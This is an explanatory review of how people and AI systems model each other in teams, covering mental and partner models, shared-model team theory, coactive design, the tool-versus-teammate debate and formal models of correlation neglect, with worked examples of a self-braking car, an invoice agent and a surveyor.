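# How People and AI Systems Model Each Other in Teams

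## What it means for a person and an AI system to model each other

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose work depends on each other's actions. A radiologist who reads scans alongside a detection program is part of such a team, as is a driver whose car keeps its own lane on the motorway. Each side acts on some representation of the other. The driver decides whether to glance at her phone based on what she expects the car to do, and the car sounds a chime or stays silent based on what its software has computed about her. The two can cover for each other's weaknesses when both representations are accurate, but if either is wrong, help may come late or not at all.

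The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" leads people to expect a companion, and he would prefer designers to speak of "supertools" or "active appliances". *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review concerned mainly with military operations, discusses his objection but keeps the word because people and AI systems can be interdependent. A soldier may rely heavily on a map, but the map has no role of its own to coordinate with the soldier's, whereas an AI system with some autonomy does. The review also rejects the idea that teammates must have equal responsibility or authority.

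### Mental models and partner models

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves, used to predict what it will do. The psychologist Kenneth Craik sketched the notion during the Second World War, when he wrote of organisms carrying a small-scale model of the outside world in their heads. By the 1980s, engineers and psychologists were using the phrase so loosely that Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, worried it had become another word for knowledge. They proposed defining a mental model by its function, which is to let a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next.

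In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman concluded that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and usually wrong in technical detail, but that they only have to be good enough to get a workable result. He had watched experienced users of pocket calculators hit the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need clearing. The habit took almost no effort, worked on every calculator and spared them from remembering which ones did.

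How accurate a person's model of an AI system needs to be depends on which parts of the model are wrong. A driver can be mistaken about nearly everything inside her car as long as she knows which obstacles it will brake for. The line between the cases an AI system gets right and the cases it gets wrong is called its error boundary, and much of the research on human-AI teams studies whether people can learn where it is.

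Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. In 1982, Kessel and Wickens found that people who had learned to control a system by hand later monitored its automatic version better than people who had only practised monitoring, and inferred that the two groups had formed different models. Rouse and Morris accepted inferences of this kind but warned that a hypothetical model that reproduces someone's performance may be a useful approximation without being the model in that person's head.

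A partner model is a person's or AI system's representation of a teammate's abilities, knowledge, goals and likely next actions. For example, a driver and a car's AI system each have a partner model of the other. Together, these two models are the team's mutual models.

### In what sense an AI system models a person

In an operational sense, an AI system models a person when it holds a representation that varies with the person's state and its actions vary with that representation. For example, a typical driver-monitoring system in a car has a camera pointed at the driver's face and software that turns the images into head angle and eyelid position. The system uses these to estimate the probability that the driver is watching the road, and the car chimes if the estimate drops below a threshold. The estimate and the rule that ties it to an action are the car's partner model.

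*Bridging the Gap*, a position paper from IBM by Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, mentions several forms the representation can take, including plain text, a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions that the system acquires through training) and a neural network. It also describes inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring people's goals from what they do. A chat assistant that stores the note "this user is new to programming" and shortens its explanations to suit also has a partner model that people can read.

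Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* that none of this amounts to understanding. In their view, researchers who credit AI systems with theory of mind, the human ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, are really observing the prediction of behaviour. People attribute mental states to the machine, including states it lacks, while the machine computes statistical predictions about people. Whether the driver gets her warning in time doesn't depend on whether the system understands her, so one can accept this description of the machinery and leave the question of understanding open.

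### What each model is for

The person's model of the AI system guides whether they rely on it, check its output or take over. Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can come from misjudging which cases the AI gets wrong. The National Academies committee judged that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from what it tells them, and control it in time. Researchers call the hoped-for result complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone.

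The AI system uses its model of the person to decide when to send a message and what to say. A warning of "truck ahead" only helps a driver who hasn't seen the truck. The system also uses the model to decide when to hand over control, since a driver deep in conversation needs more notice of approaching roadworks than one with her hands on the wheel. The model also helps it work out what the person means. If a driver tells the car to "take the next one", she could mean the next exit or the next service station, and her fuel gauge may be better evidence of which than her words.

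### Four combinations of right and wrong

Suppose the car brakes reliably for moving vehicles ahead but unreliably for stationary ones, and a truck has broken down in its lane. The driver either knows about this weakness or believes the car will brake for anything. The car's estimate of her attention is either right or wrong.

If both models are right, the team works. The driver knows that she has to respond to a stopped truck herself, so she watches for one and brakes. If her attention lapses for a moment, the car detects it and chimes. Because she knows what the car can't do, she understands that the chime may mean she needs to brake as well as look at the road.

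In another case, the driver's model of the car is right, but the car's model of her is wrong. The car may classify her as distracted and chime when she is only checking a mirror. One false alarm is harmless, but after a hundred she learns to ignore the chime or find a way around the camera. The car may also make the opposite error and classify her as attentive, without chiming, when her eyes point forward but her mind is elsewhere. Her correct belief about the car still protects her most of the time because it gives her a reason to keep watching, but nothing alerts her when her attention lapses.

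The case where the driver is wrong about the car but the car is right about her is less obvious. If she trusts the car too much and picks up her phone, the car detects this and chimes, and with luck she looks up early enough to brake. But if she keeps her eyes on the road and sees a truck ahead, the car correctly estimates that she is attentive and stays silent while she waits for it to brake. At 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, a truck 150 metres ahead is five seconds away. If she needs one second to react and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, stopping takes 30 metres plus about 64, which leaves her just under two seconds to spare. If she waits three seconds for the car to act before she starts to react, she hits the truck at about 79 kilometres an hour. The car's estimate of her attention was accurate throughout, but it did not cover her mistaken belief that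 the car would brake.

When the person and the AI system are both wrong about each other, each relies on a backup that isn't there. The driver expects the car to brake and lets her mind wander, the car's software scores her as attentive, and neither brakes. Multiplying the two error rates would underestimate how often this happens, because the errors are linked. A driver who trusts the car too much is more likely to daydream with her eyes on the road, which is the state hardest to distinguish from attention on camera. She may also take the lack of warnings as a sign that all is well.

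A driver can also be too cautious. If she believes the car will brake in fewer situations than it does, she brakes early and often and wastes some of its help. This underreliance is much less harmful here than overreliance.

### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, the human factors researcher who first formally defined situation awareness in 1988, divides it into three levels. From lowest to highest, they are perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. The attentive driver who hits the truck perceives it and understands that it is standing in her lane. Her projection fails because she wrongly predicts what her own car will do, and that prediction comes from her partner model.

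Mode confusion is a related failure in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. For example, a driver may know what lane-keeping does and still drift out of her lane because she hasn't noticed that it switched off.

Critics of situation awareness as a concept warn that explanations based on it can be circular. An investigator may infer from an operator's wrong action that she had lost situation awareness, and then use that loss to explain the action. The concept is useful only when someone measures awareness separately from the outcome, for instance by asking a driver mid-task what she expects the car to do.

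### Second-order models and mutual theory of mind

To help the driver who is watching the truck and waiting, the car would need to estimate what she thinks the car is about to do. This estimate would be a second-order model, which is a model of what a partner believes about oneself. If her eyes follow the truck while her foot rests far from the brake, she may expect the car to stop, and a car that could use these signs might announce that it isn't going to. In Norman's notation, *t* is a system, *M(t)* is the user's mental model of it, and *C(M(t))* is a scientist's model of that mental model. A second-order model in an AI system is unusual because it puts something like *C(M(t))* inside *t*.

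Most current work on the subject is called "mutual theory of mind", a name that comes from Ashok Goel's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Roboticists had already written about "mutual modelling" by 2015. *Toward Mutual Theory of Mind as a Foundation for Co-Creation*, a 2017 workshop paper by Goel, Bobbie Eicher and colleagues, describes a prototype for beginning programmers that modelled the learner's misconceptions and used that model to help the learner understand the prototype more accurately.

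In *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021) then applied the idea to conversational agents. They ran a question-answering program called Jill Watson for ten weeks in the forum of an online course with 376 students, and surveyed the students every two weeks. Once students had used the program, their ratings of how humanlike and intelligent it seemed fell below their initial expectations. The ratings changed again, by about a third of a standard deviation, between the first and fourth surveys after use began. The students' models of Jill Watson changed even though the program could not learn.

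The researchers also found that the wording of students' questions correlated with their ratings of Jill Watson. Longer and more complex questions were associated with lower opinions of the program, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, perhaps because such questions were harder for it to answer. Jill Watson did not use this pattern, and the analysis suggests only that a later agent could estimate what people think of it from how they write. The evidence is a statistical model fitted to data from one course.

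Wang and Goel (2022), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, turned the idea into a general framework with three elements. Interpretation is each side's reading of the other, feedback is the words and behaviour that follow from that reading, and mutuality means that each side's feedback shapes the other's next interpretation. The process runs in three stages, and an error at any point carries into the next step. In the car example, the car first constructs an estimate that the driver is distracted and chimes. The driver then recognises from the chime how the car has classified her, and learns something about how it works. She puts her hands on the wheel, and the car revises its estimate. Wang and Goel add that the AI should show the person that it has revised its estimate, since otherwise her picture of it will be out of date.

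Ashktorab and colleagues argue that people and AI systems get the full benefit only when both sides have at least second-order models, and that each party should be able to see and correct the other's model. They also warn of potential harm in competitive settings. For example, a system that estimates what a buyer believes about it could exploit the buyer's mistaken beliefs. Their argument is about design, and they report no experiment showing that second-order models improve results.

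### Channels and common ground

Partners get the information they need to model each other through observation channels and communication channels. An observation channel lets one partner learn about the other by observing its actions or state, without receiving a message. For example, the driver feels the wheel turn under her hands, and the car's camera follows her gaze. A communication channel lets one partner send the other a deliberate message, such as the car's chime or the driver's spoken command. Wang and Goel borrow a similar distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who separated the expressions people give on purpose from those they give off without meaning to.

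Common ground is what partners both know and know that they both know. Sending a message doesn't guarantee that its content becomes common ground. Suppose the lane markings fade and a car switches off its steering, showing a grey icon on the dashboard. The driver may not notice the icon, and even if she does, the car has no record that she knows. The car's software can treat the handover as complete only when she takes the wheel or presses a button to acknowledge it. People in conversation constantly acknowledge what they hear and barely notice doing so. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) draws on Clark and Schaefer's research into how speakers reach common ground to argue that AI explanations should involve feedback, requests for clarification and confirmations.

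### Shared models and accurate models

A team has a shared mental model when its members understand the task and the team in compatible ways. This lets them anticipate one another's needs without constant talk, and it is central to team theory, which the next section covers. But a shared model can be inaccurate. A drowsy driver may feel alert, and a camera that detects open eyes may also classify her as alert. Their agreement makes the error worse, because a disagreement would have triggered a chime and given her a reason to doubt herself.

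A person and an AI system also don't need the same information to model each other accurately. The driver may know that the child on the pavement has just dropped a ball, while the car's sensors measure the exact distance to the vehicle behind. Each needs only enough correct information about the other's picture of the situation to predict what the other will do about the child.

### Kinds of evidence

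Researchers have studied mutual models in several ways, and no method settles much alone. Psychologists built team theory mostly by studying crews of people. It identifies what partners may need to know about each other, but its extension to machines remains a hypothesis until someone tests it. Formal models can be used to calculate how much harm a wrong partner model does under certain assumptions. Controlled experiments can show that changing a partner model changes performance, but usually in short tasks where the participants have little at stake. Accident investigations reconstruct real failures in detail, but nobody investigates uneventful journeys, so they can't show how often a wrong model does harm. Field studies and usage records cover ordinary work but support weaker claims about cause. Surveys collect what people report about their own models, which may differ from the models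 they act on. For example, some of the calculator users Norman studied kept making extra key presses even though they told him the presses were only superstition.

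## What team theory says the partners must know about each other

Team theory started with human crews. In 1993 the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that teammates anticipate each other's needs by drawing on shared mental models. Other researchers later extended the theory to machines, and some came to doubt that a team's knowledge is held in its members' minds at all.

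### The four contents of a shared mental model

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse separated taskwork, the job itself, from teamwork, the coordination between the people doing it. They proposed that each member holds up to four mental models, which Andrews and colleagues (2022) describe in their review of the field, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*. The task model covers procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them. The equipment model covers the technical systems and how they work. The team model covers what teammates are like, including their habits and beliefs. The team interaction model covers who does what, who talks to whom and how often.

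*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical finance department that uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, to handle its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a memo recommending that a manager approve, reject or hold the payment. It can queue routine invoices for the next payment run, but no money leaves until the manager signs off. The manager's task model includes what makes an invoice valid, and her equipment model includes the payment software. Her team model might include the agent's tendency to misread handwritten amounts. Her interaction model includes whose job it is to check the price against the contract.

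The agent belongs under two of these headings, because it is both equipment and teammate. In a human crew, knowing how the radio works is separate from knowing how the radio operator behaves under stress. With an AI agent the two overlap, because knowing about a fault in how it reads documents also helps its partners predict what it will do next. Later researchers often merge the four models into two, one of the task and one of the team. Andrews and colleagues noted in 2022 that most AI systems built for a specific job had only a task model and made no inferences about the people using them.

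### Similar models and accurate models

Researchers usually measure how far a team shares a model by asking each member the same questions and counting the matching answers. They can also measure accuracy by comparing each answer with a correct one. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Beng-Chong Lim and Katherine Klein found that teams with more similar models performed better, and so did teams with more accurate ones. Other studies have found only a marginal effect of accuracy.

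Some theorists leave accuracy out of the definition. That makes sense in an example from Andrews and colleagues, where people walking down a corridor can all keep right or all keep left, and either works as long as everyone expects the same. But an AI system's design fixes much of its behaviour, so the person has to adopt the correct expectations. If the invoice agent lets through any price within 10% of the order, the manager has to learn that rule, because the agent can't change it to fit what she expects.

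Similarity is also a poor target for specialists, who are supposed to know different things. The psychologist Nancy Cooke proposed testing members on the knowledge their own role requires and, separately, on the knowledge their teammates' roles require. She found that teams often do better on the second test as they work together, and that their performance improves along with their scores. The second test comes closest to measuring mutual models because it shows whether members know what their teammates' jobs involve.

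*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies and found that human teams performed better when they had better team cognition, meaning the way a team organises and shares its knowledge. The link remained after accounting for how the teams behaved and how motivated they were. These are correlations, though, and cause may run both ways. Good communication and good shared models improve each other, so a team that starts well may pull further ahead.

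### Ten challenges for a machine teammate

Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues applied ideas about human coordination to software in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). In their account, an agent that works with people has to:

1. enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, maintain common ground and warn the others if it can't continue;
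2. model the other participants' intentions and actions as the work develops;
3. be predictable to its teammates and able to predict them;
4. accept direction;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. notice and interpret signals of its teammates' status and intentions;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. treat planning as something the team does together and keeps revising;
9. help direct attention to what matters;
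10. help keep down the cost of coordinating.

To meet the second and sixth challenges, an AI system needs a partner model of the person. Meeting the fifth gives the person what she needs to model the AI, and meeting the third depends on both models.

Some of the ten challenges conflict with each other. Klein and colleagues pointed out that as an agent adapts more, it may also become harder to predict. Suppose the invoice agent used to flag every price rise, but the manager approved the last twenty, so it stops flagging small ones. Its model of her has improved, but her model of it is now out of date. Likewise, every message that directs her attention to something adds to the work of coordinating. Klein and colleagues argued from how people work together and ran no experiment to show which challenges matter most.

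### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (2014), by the roboticist Matthew Johnson and his colleagues, turns similar ideas into a design method. A designer goes through a task step by step and asks who can do each step, who could help, and what the partners would need from each other for that help to work. The help may be essential to the step or may only make it more reliable. The partners' needs fall into three categories. Observability means each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

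Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for £10,800 against an order for £10,000. The manager knows from a phone call that the price was fixed. The agent has both documents but no record of the call, and because the difference is under 10%, it recommends approval without comment. The manager believes the agent flags every difference, so she signs, and the company overpays by £800. An analyst using coactive design would ask what each of them needed at that moment.

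| | The manager needs to | The agent needs to |
|---|---|---|
| See | see that the invoice and the order differ by £800 | have a record of the phone call and of whether she has opened the invoice |
| Foresee | know that it passes differences of up to 10% | predict that she will sign an unflagged memo without checking the price |
| Influence | hold the payment or lower the limit | ask her about the price and delay the payment until she answers |

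The memo could prevent the mistake by showing the £800 difference, or the agent could prevent it by asking the manager whether she had agreed to a new price. But the three requirements don't fully substitute for one another. A "hold" button is useless to a manager who sees no reason to press it, and seeing the difference doesn't help once the money has gone. To avoid the mistake, the manager doesn't need to know how the agent reads a scanned page, and the agent doesn't need a model of her personality.

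The National Academies committee's 2022 report cites a similar list, which a NATO working group drew up in 2019 for people in charge of military AI. The group's conditions for meaningful control included understanding the situation, predicting the system, being able to change its behaviour and having enough time to do so. Coactive design treats the need for time less directly.

### The case for looking at exchanges

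Cooke had helped develop the measures of what individual team members know, but she came to think that researchers were wrong to focus on individuals. In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), she and her colleagues argued that team cognition is an activity that happens in the exchanges between members, so researchers should study it at the level of the whole team and in the setting where the team works.

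One argument for this view is that adding up what the members know leaves out the communication between them. The manager and the agent could both perfectly answer a questionnaire about the 10% rule and who checks prices, but they would still overpay if she never passed on what the supplier told her.

Another argument comes from specialised roles. Cooke's laboratory studied crews of a pilot, a navigator and a camera operator flying a simulated drone. When the camera operator needs a different altitude for a clear photograph, the crew succeeds if the request reaches the pilot in time. The pilot doesn't need to understand camera settings, and teaching him about them would raise the crew's similarity score but might not produce a better photograph.

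Cooke's view also changes how to measure a team. Instead of testing members separately, a researcher can have them answer a questionnaire together, so that their personalities and habits of communication affect their answers as they affect their work. Or the researcher can cut the link between two members during a task and record who notices, who tells whom and how the message gets through. Cooke called for more team-level measurement in 2004, and in 2022 Andrews and colleagues found that researchers had still done very little of it.

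The argument is strongest against similarity scores. Team members still need models of their partners, because the camera operator has to know that the pilot controls the altitude before she can ask him to change it. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also found that team cognition predicted performance even after they accounted for behaviour, which counts against a pure interaction view. A defender of Cooke could reply that broad measures of teamwork may miss the timing and content of the exchanges she has in mind.

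Studying exchanges has a practical advantage when one partner is an AI system, because researchers can log what the person and the system each send and do, and analyse both in the same way. Rating scales and interviews were designed for people. A language model can now fill in a questionnaire, but its answers may not match whatever drives its actions.

### Does the theory hold for teams with AI?

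Andrews and colleagues found encouraging studies, but none that quantitatively linked a version of shared mental model theory for human-AI teams to better performance. Researchers used the same terms in different ways and had no agreed measures. Some described a shared model as something one robot could have by itself, although sharing is a relation between partners. As of 2022, no study had taken measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team.

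Two studies of shared understanding between people and artificial agents did not check whether the person's model matched the agent's. In 2020, Gervits and colleagues gave several robots a common store of knowledge, tested them in a virtual task with a person, and claimed the first empirical support for shared mental models in human-agent teams. But the robots shared the model only with each other, and the researchers did not measure what the person believed. In 2018, Hanna and Richards found that shared understanding between people and virtual characters was associated with trust and team performance. They measured it by asking people how much understanding they shared with the character, so a person with a confident but mistaken model could have scored well.

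Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) compared all-human teams and teams with AI more directly in *Let's Think Together!*. Teams of three played NeoCITIES, a simulation in which players coordinate an emergency response and allocate scarce resources under time pressure. Some teams had one AI member, some had two, and some were all human. Team cognition developed step by step in much the same way with and without AI, and communication sped it up. Messages about actions and explicitly shared goals were especially helpful to the teams with AI. But people trusted their AI teammates less and felt that their teams had less common understanding. Measured similarity between members' mental models was inconsistent in the teams with AI.

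These results fit Cooke's emphasis on exchanges better than they fit the idea that similar models are what matters. They also suggest that an AI teammate has to put into words some of what human teammates pick up from each other.

In *I See You*, another study using NeoCITIES, teams that included AI agents outperformed all-human teams, and those with more than one agent did best. The study also compared high and low levels of spatial awareness. Higher awareness tended to go with more similar models in the teams with agents and less similar models in the all-human teams, though the separate effects were inconclusive. The mixed teams' higher scores therefore don't show that their members understood each other better. A fast, tireless agent could raise a team's score in a dispatch simulation even if its human teammates had little idea what it was doing.

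Teams can also contain more than one AI system, which adds another pair of models to get right. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) studied a person working with AI in a team of three, with and without compatible models between the agents. It describes incompatible models as a source of dissonance that degrades the team's work.

### Tool or teammate

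Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate" is partly about partner models. People know that human teammates notice when someone is struggling, speak up when something looks wrong and take their share of the blame. If a designer calls an AI system a teammate, users may expect all this before they have seen it do anything, and Shneiderman asks whether they will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names that make clear that the system serves its users' goals and that users remain in control. Such names also free designers to provide help in ways that no human colleague would. Klein and Woods, two of the researchers who proposed the ten challenges, raised similar concerns in 2005.

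The National Academies committee conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of being effective teammates, but it wanted to keep the criteria as a goal. It argued that thinking in terms of teams draws attention to how partners back each other up and adapt to changing demands, and that the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable. A teammate doesn't have to resemble a person. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones, neither of which had to search the way a human would.

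The two sides agree that a person should be in charge, so much of their disagreement is about how the word "teammate" affects people's expectations. The committee proposed measuring an AI system's "over-promise rate", the fraction of relevant situations in which the system falls short of what people expect of it. Designers can lower the rate by improving the system or by lowering expectations. Shneiderman's objection is, in effect, a prediction that the word "teammate" will raise it.

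Other researchers think the choice is badly posed. *“Collaborating” with AI* offers a third option, in which AI is a counterpart within a larger system of work. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a 2026 conference paper by Greta Ontrup, Magdalena Wischnewski and eight colleagues, splits the dispute into three questions. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, an article from the two researchers' institute, RC Trust, these are what the system does, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it should have. The answers can differ. The invoice agent does work that a clerk used to do, and the manager may come to see it as a colleague, but neither fact makes it answerable for the £800. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

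*What's in a Name?* (2026) tests the effect of calling an AI system a teammate. In one of its three studies, 505 American undergraduates read about an AI system joining their team, described either as a tool or as a teammate. Students who read "teammate" thought the system had more capacity to think and plan, and students who rated that capacity higher also tended to find the system more useful. But once the researchers accounted for this, the "teammate" label made students find the system less useful, expect it to be harder to interact with and feel less keen to use it. Because the two effects worked against each other, a simple comparison of the groups could miss both. The students only imagined working with the system, so the study can't show whether the label changes how people check its work.

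Wiles and colleagues measured checking by giving human resources and finance managers five documents containing deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. Among the 813 managers in the analysis, the stated source of the drafts had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes.

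The label did make a difference among managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, about 23% of those in the initial survey. In this group, calling the drafter an AI employee rather than an AI tool lowered a combined score for catching real errors and avoiding false alarms by 0.07, from 0.44. Requests for further review rose by 22 percentage points, from 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost the manager money. The managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Calling the drafter a human employee produced no comparable fall in error-catching, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result.

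The subgroup result is tentative. If the 23% share held among those who finished, each label had only about 60 managers in this subgroup. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but the organisations had chosen whether to put AI on their charts, and those that did may differ in other ways. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or managers' use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did. The figures come from a March 2026 draft, while HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* refers to a version published in July under a slightly different title. Fortune (2026) reported that managers who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors, but in the March draft this holds only for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts.

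The label may have changed those managers' model of their own job more than their model of the AI. Wiles and colleagues suggest that people check a tool's output as if it were their own work, but treat an employee's output as someone else's responsibility. An AI system can't be disciplined or lose its bonus, so they recommend naming a person to be responsible for each agent's work.

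## Formal models of what a wrong partner model costs

Experiments such as those on the word "teammate" can show that people's expectations of an AI system affect their work. Researchers build formal models to calculate how much damage a particular false expectation does. They specify what each partner knows, what it gets wrong about the other and how it acts as a result, and then derive the outcome. A proven result applies to any team that meets the model's assumptions, but the proof doesn't establish whether a real team meets them.

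### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a surveyor is valuing a house with help from an AI system. She has inspected the house and knows what neighbouring houses sold for. The AI's estimate is close to hers, so she becomes more confident. But the AI used many of the same sales, so some of the agreement comes from evidence she had already taken into account. Treating overlapping sources as if they were independent is called correlation neglect, and economists had documented it in people well before they applied the idea to AI advice.

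In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculated how much harm this mistake does. In their model, there are many small clues about an unknown quantity, such as the price of the house. The person and the AI each average the clues they have. The quality of each estimate is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so doubling the clues doubles the precision. The model has three precisions: τ_0 for what anyone would know about the price before seeing any clues, τ_H for the person's estimate and τ_A for the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

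A person who thinks the sources are independent weights each by its precision. If the starting guess is μ_0, her own estimate is H and the AI's is A, she settles on

(τ_0μ_0 + τ_H H + τ_A A) / T, where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

Her loss is the average squared error of this figure. A source with precision τ has an error variance of 1/τ and a weight of τ/T, so it contributes (τ/T)² × 1/τ = τ/T². The three contributions add up to T/T², or 1/T, and if the sources really were independent, that would be the whole loss. But the shared clues make her error and the AI's error move together, with a covariance of λ/τ_H. This adds 2 × (τ_H/T) × (τ_A/T) × (λ/τ_H), which simplifies to 2λτ_A/T². Her expected loss is therefore

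1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

In this example, τ_0 = 1, τ_H = 8 and λ = 0.8, so the surveyor already has four-fifths of the AI's clues. The table compares her loss when she ignores the overlap with her loss when she allows for it perfectly.

| AI's precision | Surveyor alone | AI alone | Surveyor with AI, ignoring overlap | Surveyor with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.110 |
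| 8 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.091 |

The weak AI makes her estimate worse. It has a little new information, but she gives so much extra weight to the clues they share that the rest of her evidence counts for too little. When the AI is as good as she is, their combined estimate is better than either alone, despite her double-counting. An AI with a precision of 10 still improves her estimate, but its own estimate is better than the combined one. It already has all 8 of her clues (80% of 10), so her input can only distort its estimate. This is also the strongest AI the model allows at this overlap, because a stronger one would have to share more clues with her than she has.

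These differences are modest. If house prices in the area vary by about £30,000 around the starting guess, her typical error is £10,000 when she works alone, about £10,280 with the weak AI and about £9,630 with the AI that matches her.

Amin and colleagues also calculated the thresholds for these changes. In general, a weak AI does harm only if the overlap is above one half. In the surveyor's case, the AI starts to help her once its precision passes 5.4, and above 9 the AI alone does better than the two together. If the overlap were above about 0.94, the two together would not beat both the surveyor alone and the AI alone at any level of AI precision.

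The surveyor in this model knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so publishing its accuracy rate wouldn't help her. Her partner model is wrong only about where the AI's information comes from. The experiments in the next section study a different mistake, misjudging the AI's error boundary.

A person who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse for seeing the AI's estimate, because she could always ignore it. So any harm in the model must come from how people use the advice. Amin and colleagues proved a general version of this for squared error and several other measures of loss. The benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for the gap between the person's decision and the best possible one.

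They also conclude that if AI systems keep improving and people keep ignoring the overlap, the AI alone will eventually outperform the pair. This holds only if the AI can keep finding new clues until it overtakes the pair. If the surveyor can smell damp and the AI has no access to clues of that kind, for example, its precision might peak at 8.5. It would then never reach 9, and the pair would always stay ahead. The model also assumes that the AI picks up new clues at random from a fixed pool, so the overlap stays constant as the AI improves. The overlap would change if the AI gained a new sensor, or if the surveyor spent less time on sales data and more time in the attic.

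### When distrust helps

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, extends the model to yes-or-no decisions. It separates two faults a person's partner model can have. One is in how far she recognises the overlap. The other is in her trust, meaning the weight she puts on the AI's evidence as a fraction of the weight her own beliefs about it would justify.

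In this version, a weak AI can make someone who ignores the overlap less accurate only if λ is greater than 1 minus half her trust. If λ is again 0.8 and she trusts the AI fully, it makes her less accurate until its capability reaches 60% of hers. With half trust, that threshold falls to 20%, and with a trust of 0.4 or less the AI never makes her less accurate. Her distrust partly cancels her double-counting, so a training course that restored her trust without teaching her about the overlap could lower her accuracy. But distrust also wastes the advice of a strong AI. Halving her trust lowers the point at which the AI does better alone from 1.16 to 1.12 times her capability.

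Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with help. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. Workers using GPT-4o scored 85%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone, and workers using Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

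The experiment hardly tests the claim that a weak AI can do harm, because at the measured level of trust, harm requires an overlap above 0.86. The estimated overlap was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and only about 0.2 in mathematics, the subject where it was highest. The data also ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but were insufficient to determine how much of it they recognised. Underreliance was the more important problem in this setting.

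Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that settled disagreements between the worker and the AI using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. The rule scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the workers with GPT-4o, but 1.4 points lower with Llama. The researchers suggest that the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, which the rule couldn't do. People can learn from an answer's content as well as its source's track record, but the formal model leaves out the content.

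According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's press release, high overlap and correlation neglect hurt performance more when the AI is more capable. In the surveyor's case, this is true only while the AI is weak. Her loss rises until the AI's precision reaches about 2.1, then falls steadily as precision increases further.

### Inferring a person's goal from her actions

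An AI system can also give evidence too much weight when it infers what a person wants. For example, a kitchen robot might be helping a cook who is equally likely to be making soup or salad. She takes three ingredients in turn, each of which fits soup better than salad. What probability should the robot then assign to soup?

The software can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that she is making soup if it has a figure for how often she picks the ingredient that fits her dish. At an assumed 90%, each choice is nine times as likely if she is making soup (0.9 divided by 0.1). Three such choices multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, raising the probability of soup from 50% to 99.9%. But if she is distracted, or doesn't know where things are, and really picks the fitting ingredient only 60% of the time, each choice is only 1.5 times as likely if she is making soup (0.6 divided by 0.4).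 The odds should then rise to 3.375 to 1, a probability of 77%.

The difference matters when the robot has to decide whether to ask. Suppose starting on the wrong dish wastes ten minutes and a question takes one. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. The software estimates that chance at about one in 730, so the robot starts chopping vegetables for soup. The real chance is 23%, so the cook loses 2.3 minutes on average, when a question would have taken one. If the robot instead mistook a careful cook for a careless one, it would keep asking unnecessary questions.

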